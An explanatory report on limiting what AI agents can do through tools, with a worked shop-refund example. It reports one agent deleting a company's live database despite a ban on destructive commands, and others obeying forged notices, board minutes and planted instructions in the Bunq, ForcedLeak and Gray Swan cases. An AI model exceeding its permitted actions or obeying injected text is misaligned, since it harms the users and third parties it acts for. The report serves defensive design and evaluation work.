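# Limiting what an AI model can do through its tools when its outputs cannot be fully trusted

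## How a language model acts through tools

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On its own, it can draft an email but cannot send it. Developers enable it to act by connecting it to tools, which are ordinary programs that search a database, send a message, run code or move money. A language model that runs in a loop with such tools, so that its outputs lead to actions, is called an AI agent.

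A reader can ignore a model's mistake in a chat window, but a tool that acts on a mistake may delete a file or pay the wrong person. Developers can make the model err less often, and they can also restrict what its tools will do regardless of its output. Knowing where an agent turns text into action helps explain how these two protections differ.

### The agent loop

The developer of an application first describes each tool the model may use, giving its name, what it does, and what arguments (inputs) it takes. The examples in OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, include a tool that fetches the weather, one that looks up an account, and one that issues a refund for a lost order. The application sends these descriptions to the model along with the user's request. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model receives only a tool's description and, later, whatever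 the program behind the tool returned, never the program itself.

The model then produces either an answer in ordinary language or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named program with given arguments. Both are strings of tokens, and the application tells them apart by their format, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). For a question about the weather in Paris, the tool call would contain the weather tool's name and the argument "Paris". The call itself does not fetch the weather. The application reads it and decides whether to run the program. If the program runs, the application adds the result to the conversation as text and sends the whole conversation back to the model, including the tool descriptions, the original request, the model's call and the result. The model then produces another call or an answer,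 and the cycle repeats until it answers.

So the model never executes anything. For some tools, such as web search, the AI company's servers run the call instead of the developer's application, and they may run several searches before the developer's code receives a response. Anthropic explains that even then, the model only emits a request and other software carries it out. In this report, a tool path is the whole route from a model's output, through a tool, to an effect on data, money, machines or people. Every tool path passes through ordinary code that somebody wrote in advance.

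### A shop's support agent

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent with a customer support worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. The employer has to trust the worker to give money back for good reasons, but some customers falsely claim that an earlier refund never arrived, and others make threats. The firm gives the worker rules and still expects customers to mislead the worker sometimes. OpenAI argues that an agent in that job is in the same position, because it acts for the firm while outsiders supply much of the text it works from.

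Suppose an online shop gives the job to an agent. The shop's software opens a new conversation for each email to the support address and puts the same instruction before each email, telling the agent to help the customer and follow the returns policy. The agent can look up an order by its number, send an email to any address, and refund an order. The shop is the agent's user. The customers' emails are untrusted content, meaning text the agent reads that neither its user nor its developer wrote or vouched for.

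In an honest request, a customer writes that the lamp in order 4182 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The model receives the shop's instruction, the three tool descriptions and the email, and outputs a lookup call with the number 4182. The shop's software queries the order database and adds the record to the conversation, showing one lamp at $40, delivered on Tuesday. On its second pass, the model outputs a refund call for order 4182 and $40. The software sends this to the payment service, which issues the refund, and then adds a confirmation to the conversation. On the third pass, the model outputs an email call with a short apology, which the software sends. On the fourth, it writes a sentence for the shop's log, and the loop ends. The model wrote perhaps a hundred words in all, and the software carried out every action that involved the database, the customer's card or the customer's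 inbox.

### Mistakes with nobody interfering

Any of those passes can go wrong even if everyone involved is honest. Costa and colleagues note that models misread what a user wants or make calls the task does not need, and the consequences can resemble those of an attack. The customer with the broken lamp might mention an older order in passing, and the model might refund that one. If the customer forgot to give an order number, the model might fill in a plausible one.

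PocketOS, a software company, lost its live database to a guess of this sort. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, relays the account of its chief executive, Jeremy Crane. A coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a practice copy of its systems, when it encountered a credential mismatch. While trying to fix this, it deleted the live database, although its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless somebody explicitly asked for one. The backups were lost too. The company had created the access token for routine work and did not realise that it also gave access to the live system, according to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*.

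When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied, "I guessed instead of verifying." The model generated that reply after the event, so it is weak evidence of what went on inside the model. The sequence of events is more informative. Nobody had planted anything for the agent to read, and the developers had explicitly prohibited destructive commands. But that prohibition was just more text in the model's input, and it did not stop the model from producing the command.

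Harmless text can also set off a wrong action. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) simulated an email assistant on the language model Phi-3. They told it to summarise the user's emails and never to carry out requests it found in them. In one email, a colleague planning a team event asked for a reply with the subject line "Confirm". The assistant emitted a call to send the reply, although the colleague had meant the request for a human reader.

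### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means deliberately placing instructions in content a model reads, to make it do something its user did not ask for. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name after Riley Goodside demonstrated the trick on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an instruction to ignore the request and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt, and did so again when Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain directions designed to trick it.

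Goodside typed the injected text directly, but an agent comes across such text while working, where an outsider has left it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a system that scores job applications. A candidate uses a hidden line in a CV to tell the model to approve it for interview.

Injected text can also sit inside a firm's own records. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, tested the assistant in a digital bank's app by sending a customer €0.02 with instructions in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant fetched the bank's records, which included those instructions. The researchers were able to make the assistant deliver a phishing message this way, though no money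 was stolen in the test. Their company, Blue41, sells security for AI agents. The shop is open to the same kind of attack if customers can type delivery notes when they place an order, because the lookup tool will later return those notes as part of the shop's own data.

These attacks have changed since 2022. OpenAI reports that models became less vulnerable to blunt commands and that the most effective attacks came to resemble the methods con artists use on people. In one 2025 example, the email read like a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. Among ordinary action items, its writers claimed that the recipient's assistant had full authorisation to process employee profiles and should submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked in half of the tests. Recognising such an email is about as hard as recognising a lie, and often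 has to be done without the facts that would expose it. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist this kind of persuasion better than a person does, but adds that relying on one is not always feasible or affordable.

### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Programmers faced a similar confusion long before language models. Many websites keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. A careless programmer may build such a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, for instance a username between two quotation marks. A visitor who types a quotation mark ends the name early, and anything typed after it becomes part of the command. In Willison's example of this attack, known as SQL injection, the visitor adds a command to delete the table of users, and the database runs it.

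Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder where the username belongs, and sends the username separately. The database fixes the structure of the command before it fills in the name, so it treats whatever the visitor typed, including quotation marks and commands, only as a name to search for. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) that this works because SQL has a grammar, which lets a parser, the part of the database that analyses commands, tell code from data.

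In September 2022 Willison hoped for the same arrangement in language models, with one slot for the instruction and another for the data. A reader replied that an OpenAI model already had two such slots and that text injected into the data slot still worked. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that the idea looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture.

The slots fail because the application joins the shop's instruction, the tool descriptions, the email and the lookup results into a single string, and the model computes from the whole string which token is likely to come next. A database can fix the structure of a command before the data arrives, but the model's computation has no such step. As David C. writes, "There is only ever 'next token'." In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) quotes a programmer who made the same point by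 noting that the fixes for SQL injection correct errors of syntax, and a prompt has no formal syntax to correct.

Chat models receive markers that label each stretch of text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and AI companies train them to give these sources different weight. But the markers are tokens in the same string as the text they label, and training only makes the model tend to weight the sources differently. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that a text's style largely overrides its label in the models they probed. These models internally represent a command written in a user's style as coming from the user, even when it is labelled as tool output.

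Zverev and colleagues proposed a way to measure how well a model keeps instructions and data apart. They inserted a small side task into the data, such as a question about the name for a group of crows in a passage that the model was supposed to classify as positive or negative. If the output contained the word "murder", the model had answered the question instead of treating it as part of the passage. Of the side tasks that a model carries out when they appear in its instructions, the score is the share that it ignores when they appear in the data. None of the models they tested scored high. Those models are now old, and researchers have since tried to build the boundary into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025), for example, encodes data differently from instructions inside the model, which improves the score. Even a better score only measures how often a model keeps the two apart, whereas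 a parameterised database query guarantees that data is never treated as instructions.

Even a perfect boundary would leave a problem, because much useful work consists of acting on requests in the data. Costa and colleagues mention a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The agent has to read the list and then carry out the tasks it finds there. Similarly, the shop wants its agent to treat "please refund my lamp" as a reason to consider a refund, and "the returns team has already approved this" as an unverified claim by a stranger. Both sentences may appear in the same email, and the agent can't distinguish them by grammar because they differ in who has the authority to decide what.

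### A manipulated request

Suppose instead that the lamp in order 4182 arrived intact, and the customer, who wants to cheat the shop, emails to ask which bulb it takes. Further down the email, the customer has added a paragraph that looks like an internal notice. In it, the customer claims that the returns team has approved a full refund for the order, and tells the support assistant to issue it and then send the delivery address for order 4183 to an outside address for a courier check.

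The shop's software places the email after the standing instruction, as it does with every email. The model emits a lookup call for order 4182, which returns a record of one delivered lamp priced at $40. If the model treats the notice as coming from the shop, it next emits a refund call for order 4182 and $40. This call is identical to the one it emitted when the lamp was broken and the request was honest, and nothing in it records what led the model to produce it. The payment service moves the money. The model then emits a lookup call for order 4183, which returns another customer's name and address, and an email call that sends them to the attacker. Last, it answers the question about the bulb. Each call names a real tool and has valid arguments, and the software runs each one just as it ran the calls for the honest request.

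Meta had a comparable failure in the spring of 2026. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that attackers took over Instagram accounts, including the Obama White House's, by chatting with the company's AI support assistant. In a video that circulated on Telegram, an attacker told the assistant to link an account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code allowed a password reset. Meta later counted 20,225 hijacked accounts. It said that the AI tool worked as intended, but that a bug in separate code meant the system did not check whether the email address belonged to the account (Help Net Security, *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts*, 2026). The incident is therefore not a clear example of prompt injection, and the attackers also typed their requests directly to the assistant rather than hiding text in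 something it would read.

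## A reliable model and a bounded effect are different properties

After losing $40 and a customer's address to a forged notice, the shop could look for a model that acts on fewer forged emails. It could also change the software that runs the agent's calls, so that the model can do less damage when it does act on one. These two fixes provide different assurances and require different kinds of evidence.

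### Two definitions

Reliability means how seldom a model's outputs are wrong or harmful over a stated range of inputs. To make a claim about it exact, someone has to choose a collection of inputs D, a rule for which outputs count as bad, and a number e. The claim is then:

P(the output is bad, for an input drawn at random from D) ≤ e

For the shop, D could be a month of ordinary support emails, a bad output could be a refund call that breaks the returns policy, and e could be 2%. The shop would test the claim by running the model on a sample of those emails and counting the bad outputs.

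An effect bound is a statement of the worst that can happen through a tool path, true for every output the model could produce. If S is the set of effects the shop is willing to risk, the claim is:

for every output y, the effect of y lies in S

An example of a bounded effect is that no refund call, whatever its arguments, moves more than $50. Counting emails would not establish this. Someone has to read the code between the model and the payment service and check that no sequence of tokens can get a larger payment through it. The $50 cap in that code is a tool limit, which is a restriction outside the model on which tool calls take effect or what they can do.

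Reliability depends on the input distribution D, while an effect bound holds for any input. An outsider who writes to the shop changes D, so a 2% error rate on honest emails gives no information about the error rate on forged notices. The $50 bound holds whatever the model outputs in response to a forged notice. But the bound assumes that the code works as intended and that the agent has no other route to the money. If the agent can also hand out gift cards, a cap on refunds does not limit the shop's total loss.

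The severity of an agent's violations in testing doesn't limit how much harm it can do later. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures agents under natural variation and accidental faults, but not under deliberate attack. Its safety score is one minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of its violations, where a low-severity violation counts 0.25 and a high-severity one counts 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, always with low severity, therefore scores 0.99, and so does an agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, always with high severity. The paper leaves this score out of its overall average because averaging would hide rare catastrophes.

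Even the severity figure is only an average over the violations that occurred during testing. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A test of a few hundred tasks can easily miss the catastrophic ones.

### A system for each combination

Neither property implies the other, and real systems show all four combinations. PocketOS, the company that lost its live database, was using a capable model for a routine task. According to the PocketOS chief executive's account in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the cloud host, Railway, let a single call wipe a storage volume without asking for confirmation. The call also wiped the backups, because they were on the same volume as the live data.

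Google built a refund agent on its Gemini model, with a gateway between the agent and the database that compares each call with fixed transaction limits. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes an attack in which a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to refund $10,000. The gateway can block that refund. Google does not count an instruction telling the model never to refund more than the order's value as a hard boundary, because prompt injection can get past it.

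An experiment on a simulated bank fills the other two cells with a single model. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested an agent running on the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that injects instructions into the data an agent reads. They paired each task with each attacker's goal and ran the pairs twice, for 288 cases. In one condition, the payment tool carried out every call the model made. In the other, a policy check, a program outside the model that allows or denies each tool call by fixed rules, allowed payments only to people the user had named or dealt with before.

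| | No effect bound on the tool path | Effect bound on the tool path |
|---|---|---|
| **Model seldom errs at the job** | PocketOS's coding agent: one call could delete the live database and its backups | Google's refund agent: the gateway blocks refunds above a fixed limit |
| **Model often errs at the job** | Bank agent without the check: it issued the attacker's call in 142 of 288 cases, and the attacker's goal was met in 134 | Bank agent with the check: it issued the attacker's call in 122 of 288 cases, and none of those calls ran |

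Neither TechSpot nor Help Net Security gives an error rate for the models in the upper row. Their placement is therefore based on a general judgement that capable models do routine work well, whereas the lower row is based on counts.

A bound limits what an agent can do through one tool path, and an agent can have several. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes an agent running on Anthropic's Claude that ordered stock for a newsroom vending machine and set the prices. In its second version, the agent had a starting balance of $1,000 and could spend at most $80 on an order. A reporter then showed it forged board minutes that suspended all for-profit sales, and it made everything free. The cap still limited orders, but it did not apply to prices, so the agent could give away all the stock on the shelves.

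### Inducing an action and authorising it

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, builds a defence on a closely related distinction, between inducing an action and authorising it. Text induces an action when it leads a model to propose a tool call, but under this defence that is never grounds for letting the call run. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent can learn the file's identifier only from search results, so those results have to influence its next call. If they also contain a request to copy the report to an attacker, obeying it would add a recipient whom the user never approved.

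The defence, called SARA, sits between the agent and its tools:

- At the start, SARA turns the user's request into a short contract that lists the permitted operations, objects and recipients.
- It examines each tool output in isolation from the user's request, and records any action the text urges, along with the arguments.
- Once it has recorded such an action, it reviews every later call that would change something in the outside world. The call must serve the contract, and each argument needs support from the user, from an earlier call that SARA allowed, or from a harmless default.
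- An address that first arrived as part of an urged action gains no authority by turning up again in later results.

The researchers ran 8,730 attacks from AgentDojo and a second benchmark, AgentDyn, against agents built on two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, ranged from about 16% to 33% without a defence and from 0.06% to 0.63% with SARA. When no attack was present, SARA reduced utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, by 6 to 12 percentage points. In a further test with GPT-4o-mini, switching off the record of urged actions raised the attack success rate to just over 3% on both benchmarks.

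The design separates inducing a tool call from authorising it, but the evaluation does not measure them separately. It counts only attacks that reached their goal, so the results don't distinguish a call that SARA rejected from one that the model never proposed. This combined figure can be misleading. In the paper's tests with no defence, Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 4% on AgentDojo, against 15% for the larger Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the smaller model's failures at using tools, which ended many runs before an attack could take effect.

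Yu and colleagues counted attempts and effects separately. Their policy check reduced the share of cases in which Gemma issued the attacker's call only from 49% to 42%, but the share in which the call ran fell to zero. When they put Llama 3.3 70B behind the same rules, it issued the attacker's call in 41% of cases, and the check blocked it every time.

The low numbers for the two defences also mean different things. SARA's reviews depend on judgements about meaning, which can be wrong, and the paper describes it as a runtime mechanism "rather than a formal security guarantee". Its 0.06% therefore measures the reliability of the agent and SARA together. In the bank experiment, the program compares the recipient of a payment with a list. That comparison is the reason to expect no payment to a stranger, and zero in 288 cases is the expected result if the code is correct.

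The bound still covers only what the rule describes. In 8 of the 288 cases, the attacker ordered a payment, the agent redirected it to someone already in the user's transaction history, and the check allowed it.

### The refund example in numbers

Suppose the shop's refund tool accepts any amount, and each manipulated email has a 0.5% chance of producing the refund its writer wants. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 200 of them all fail is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so an attacker who sends 200 emails has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

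A model ten times better, with a 0.05% chance per email that an attack succeeds, brings that down to about 10%. The attacker can get back to 63% by sending 2,000 emails, which costs very little. When an attack does succeed, the better model doesn't reduce the loss, because the attacker still gets the refund they asked for, up to the most the payment service will pay.

Real attempts are seldom independent, so the 63% is best read as an illustration of how a small chance grows with repetition. Sending the same email 200 times may barely improve the attacker's chances if the model reliably ignores that wording. An attacker who learns from each reply can do better than the calculation suggests, and one who finds a wording that works can reuse it immediately.

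Suppose the shop keeps the worse model but limits the refund tool to $50 per refund and $1,000 per day. A few lines of code check both limits before each payment. An email still has a 0.5% chance of fooling the model, but the shop can no longer lose more than $1,000 a day through refunds, even if an attacker controls every word the model produces. Over a year, losses could still reach $365,000.

Ordinary mistakes are too small to reach either limit. If the agent makes 50 refund decisions a day and wrongly pays out $40 in 2% of them, it loses about $40 a day, or $14,600 a year. A model with half the error rate would save the shop $7,300 a year, so reliability is more useful than a bounded effect against this kind of loss.

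The daily limit also creates a new way to hurt the shop. Twenty fraudulent refunds of $50 use up the whole budget, and the software then rejects every honest customer's refund until midnight. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes a similar effect with approvals. A user approves a reply, which permits the agent to send one message. If an injected instruction makes the agent send something else first, that message uses up the approval and the system blocks the user's reply. A separate limit for each customer, which OpenAI gives as an example of a sensible control, would make it harder to use up the shop's budget, though an attacker might open several accounts.

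### What a check can enforce

A limit can stop a refund, but it cannot ensure that a customer who deserves one gets it. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines which policies can be enforced by a large class of security mechanisms, those that monitor a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a policy. A policy check on tool calls belongs to this class, although it usually denies the call and lets the agent continue. Schneider considers this difference immaterial.

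Such a check has only the steps so far to go on. It has no access to what the program will do later, or to what it would have done with other inputs. Schneider derives three conditions that any policy must meet if a check of this kind is to enforce it:

- The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right. The program might stop at any moment, so a check cannot allow a violation in the hope of a later remedy.
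- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Informally, each requires that some bad thing never happens. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The check only has to record whether the program has read a file. It allows everything until the program reads one, then blocks any attempt to send. The shop's daily limit works the same way, but the check records a running total.

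In another of his examples, a seller has taken a customer's money. A check can block every action except delivering the service, but it cannot stop the seller from doing nothing. Guaranteed delivery is not a safety property, because the seller could always still deliver later, so there is no step at which the check could detect a violation. The same applies to a rule that every customer with a broken lamp eventually gets a refund. Halting the agent would not enforce this rule, because a halted agent cannot issue the refund.

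Adding a deadline is of limited help. If the shop promises a refund within two days, a violation happens at a definite moment, but a check cannot prevent it because it cannot stop time from passing. A program that can also insert its own actions, unlike the mechanisms Schneider studied, could issue the refund just before the deadline. But it would need its own rule for who deserves a refund, so ordinary code would make that decision instead of the model.

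Ensuring that the agent's answers are true is a different problem. If the shop keeps a table of which bulb fits which lamp, a check can compare the agent's answer with the table and hold back a wrong one, but the customer still needs a correct answer from somewhere. No such table exists for most of what a model writes. For example, the sequence of tool calls doesn't show whether the lamp really arrived broken.

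Schneider's result also implies that enforcing a stricter policy always enforces a looser one. The strictest policy forbids every action. Dongol notes that a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure under his definition, and concludes that developers must test separately whether the agent still completes its tasks.

Schneider gives two practical requirements for any such check. It must detect every relevant step, which is hard when a system has many ways to send a message, some of them obscure. The program being checked must also be unable to alter the check. If the shop kept its running total in a file the agent could edit, the $1,000 limit would again depend on the model.

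### The argument for tool limits

OpenAI recommends designing agents so that manipulation does limited damage even when it succeeds. An August 2026 essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly makes a similar case and states it more bluntly: "the injection isn't the breach; the action is." The reasoning has four steps:

1. A model's outputs can be wrong.
2. Some effects are unacceptable at any frequency.
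3. A check outside the model can prevent those effects without depending on the model's judgement.
4. Developers should therefore limit the effects, whatever else they do to improve the model.

The models in these experiments can clearly produce wrong outputs. Much better models could make errors very rare, but the argument would still hold, because no finite test can show that the error rate is zero. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. This bound applies only to inputs like those tested. Dongol similarly points out that a benchmark of known attacks cannot show that all attacks fail.

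For some effects, the tolerable frequency is lower than anyone can demonstrate by testing the model. The argument needs only this weaker claim. The claim about unacceptable effects is too strong, because aviation regulators set a tolerable rate even for catastrophes. Rabanser and colleagues cite a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the calculation above, supporting that target from testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure.

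Whether an effect belongs in that group depends on the system around it. The shop can accept a wrong $40 refund as a normal business expense. Deleting a live database is a disaster if the backups are deleted too, but only a temporary disruption if a copy exists somewhere the agent cannot reach.

The argument depends mostly on the step about the model's judgement, which holds only under certain conditions. The O'Reilly essay requires the check to be ordinary code, since a second language model could be fooled by the same text. The action must also arrive as a structured call with separate fields. If the agent writes "please approve the invoice" instead, something has to interpret the sentence, probably another model. The code should also compare the call with the firm's own records. When an email asks the agent to "wire them their balance", the model may extract an amount from the email, but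 the check should look up the actual balance.

Ordinary code can still rely on a bad rule or an outdated list. The essay recounts an attack called ForcedLeak, which researchers at the security company Noma disclosed in September 2025. They put instructions into a web form that fed a Salesforce customer database. When an employee later asked an AI agent to process the entry, the agent sent customer data to an outside server. The server's domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses, but its registration had expired and the researchers had bought it for about $5. A check against that list would have approved the transfer. That approval would not have depended on the model's judgement, so the third step can hold without preventing the effect.

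The conclusion therefore applies to effects that someone can describe in advance in terms a program can test, such as an amount, a recipient or a file location. Whether an email is phishing cannot be specified that way. For such judgments, the essay recommends letting the model decide, making the consequences reversible, and sending cases with larger consequences to a person.

Limits that stop attacks can also block legitimate work. In the bank experiment, utility with no attack present was 79% without the policy check and 71% with it, although with only 16 tasks the difference could be chance. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the payee's account number appears only in the bill. The check refuses accounts that the user has neither named nor paid before, so it refuses the genuine payee as well as the attacker.

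## How reliable models are, with and without an attacker

Whether a check that refuses some genuine payees is worthwhile depends partly on how often the model behind it goes wrong. Researchers have measured this most closely for prompt injection, where published attack success rates range from zero to above 90%. Some of that spread comes from how they ran the tests.

### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan held with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. 464 people competed for a share of $40,000 by trying to hijack agents running on 13 models.

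Each participant saw a conversation in which a user had given an agent an ordinary task. The participant could fill in one piece of outside content, such as the body of an email or a comment in a code file. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, agents that work on code, and agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. In one scenario, a user asks which emails are urgent, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

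Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. The success rate was lowest against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Every model failed at least once, and in the main rounds Opus 4.5 did so in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

General ability was a poor predictor of resistance to attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score about 85% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attackers succeeded against Kimi K2 in only 4.8% of attempts. Across all the models, the correlation between science score and attack success rate was weak and not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues think how a company trains its models matters more.

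The participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they were trying to produce, advantages that outsiders usually lack. The researchers therefore treat the participants' success rates as an upper bound on what one planted message can achieve, not as a forecast of real attacks. However, the requirement to hide the attack lowers these rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of runs, but only about half of those runs also met the concealment requirement. The online shop loses $40 on a fraudulent refund even if the agent openly mentions it in its log, so the higher figure is the relevant one for the shop.

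### One model, several rates

Claude Opus 4.5 has at least three published attack success rates for a single attempt, all based on Gray Swan's tests. The first is the competition's 0.5%, which counts every attempt, including clumsy ones. The second is 2.5%, from Dziemian and colleagues, who collected 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and reran them on all the models. The third is 4.7%, which The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports from a separate benchmark of attacks that Gray Swan rated as very strong.

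The origin of the attacks matters as much as their number. In the rerun, none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks gathered from weak ones will therefore overestimate how well it resists attack.

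Attackers also succeed more often when they get more tries. On the benchmark of very strong attacks, their success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% with one try to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each try had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been about 38% after ten tries and more than 99% after a hundred. The gap suggests that the model's failures are concentrated in some test cases, where attacks succeed within a few tries, while in others the model resists all hundred.

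Attack success rates also differ by setting. Over the whole competition, attackers succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on tool-calling agents, 3.1% on agents that operate a screen, and 2.5% on coding agents. Some models did not follow this order. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost twice as vulnerable when operating a screen (16.2%) as when calling tools (8.9%), so a good result in one setting is weak evidence about another.

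Unlike a fixed collection of attacks, an attacker can also adapt, changing the text after seeing what the model did with the last version. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attackers could defeat twelve published defences.

Attackers can adapt most easily in a live conversation. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports tests in which Cisco's researchers sent adversarial prompts to 15 models, either as single messages or over several turns. Against GPT-5.4, 2.7% of the single-message attacks succeeded, compared with 24.7% of those over several turns. Three of Amazon's models were more vulnerable to single messages, including Nova Micro, where 64.9% of single-message attacks succeeded and 30.9% of those over several turns did. These attacks appear to have come through the conversation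 rather than planted content, so they resemble the chats with Meta's support assistant more than a poisoned web page. The shop avoids part of this problem because its software opens a new conversation for each email.

### Claude Opus 5, with and without safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, contains four separate measurements of resistance to prompt injection. A system card is the report on capabilities and safety that an AI company publishes with a new model. Two of the card's figures have circulated widely. Attacks on the model alone had a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts, and none succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards switched on.

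Those safeguards are probes and a setting called auto mode. The probes inspect tool results and flag text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. Auto mode adds a classifier, a program trained to sort inputs into categories, to block tool calls that look dangerous. The figures below are for Opus 5 with extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

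| Test | Attacker | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark | 1,130 fixed attacks, chosen because they worked on many models | 0.2% with one try, 2.0% within 15 | No figure |
| Coding | Automated, trained on the same scenarios against earlier models; 200 tries per scenario | 0.56% of tries; 13 of 40 scenarios | Probes: 0.18% of tries; 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a screen | Automated, trained directly on the scenarios; 200 tries per scenario | 0.54% of tries; 1 of 14 scenarios | Probes: 0.25% of tries; 1 of 14 scenarios |
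| Browsing | Attacks by professional testers; 10 tries per scenario | 3.70% of tries; 11 of 129 scenarios | Auto mode: no successes in 129 scenarios |

The share of tries that succeed can differ widely from the share of scenarios in which at least one try succeeds. In the coding test, roughly 1 try in 180 succeeded, but the successes were spread over a third of the scenarios. In the browser test, 3.70% of 1,290 tries succeeded. Those roughly 48 successes all came from 11 scenarios, so attacks in those scenarios worked more than 40% of the time. A firm whose agent does similar tasks would learn little from the overall rate.

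With auto mode on, Anthropic recorded no successful attacks, but at 95% confidence, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable to an attacker who gets ten tries. Anthropic tested the bare model and the full set of safeguards, but not the probes alone, which is a setting many people use. Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the browser test, always has the probes on, even when the user has not chosen auto mode.

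Some of the improvement clearly comes from the model. Without any safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% of tries for the previous version, Claude Opus 4.8, to 3.70% for Opus 5 in the browser test, and from 7.03% to 0.56% in the coding test. But resistance did not rise steadily with capability. Mythos 5, which is more capable than Opus 5 in some areas, did well on Gray Swan's benchmark, where attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time within 15 tries, but they succeeded in 29.7% of tries in the browser test. Sonnet 5, a smaller model, did worse than Mythos 5 on the benchmark, at 5.9%, but better in the browser test, at 0.93%.

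Anthropic says its adaptive tests favour the attacker, who gets many tries at a known scenario. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. In the coding test, however, the automated attacker had been trained only against earlier models, and training it against Opus 5 might have produced a higher success rate. When the card came out, Anthropic was still preparing a public bug bounty in which people would attack Opus 5 directly.

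### The range across current models

At the start of December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, and the company keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in training data. In the prompt injection tests, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, iAfrica reported. Nemotron is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Attackers compromised Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model and among the most capable, 64.7% of the time, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

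The 2.3% for Argon and the 2.0% for Opus 5 may come from different versions of the benchmark, so the small difference between them means little. The gap between 2.3% and 94.3% is too large to dismiss for that reason. It matters to any firm that hosts its own model to save money or keep its data in-house, because the firm must also supply any probes and classifiers it wants around the model.

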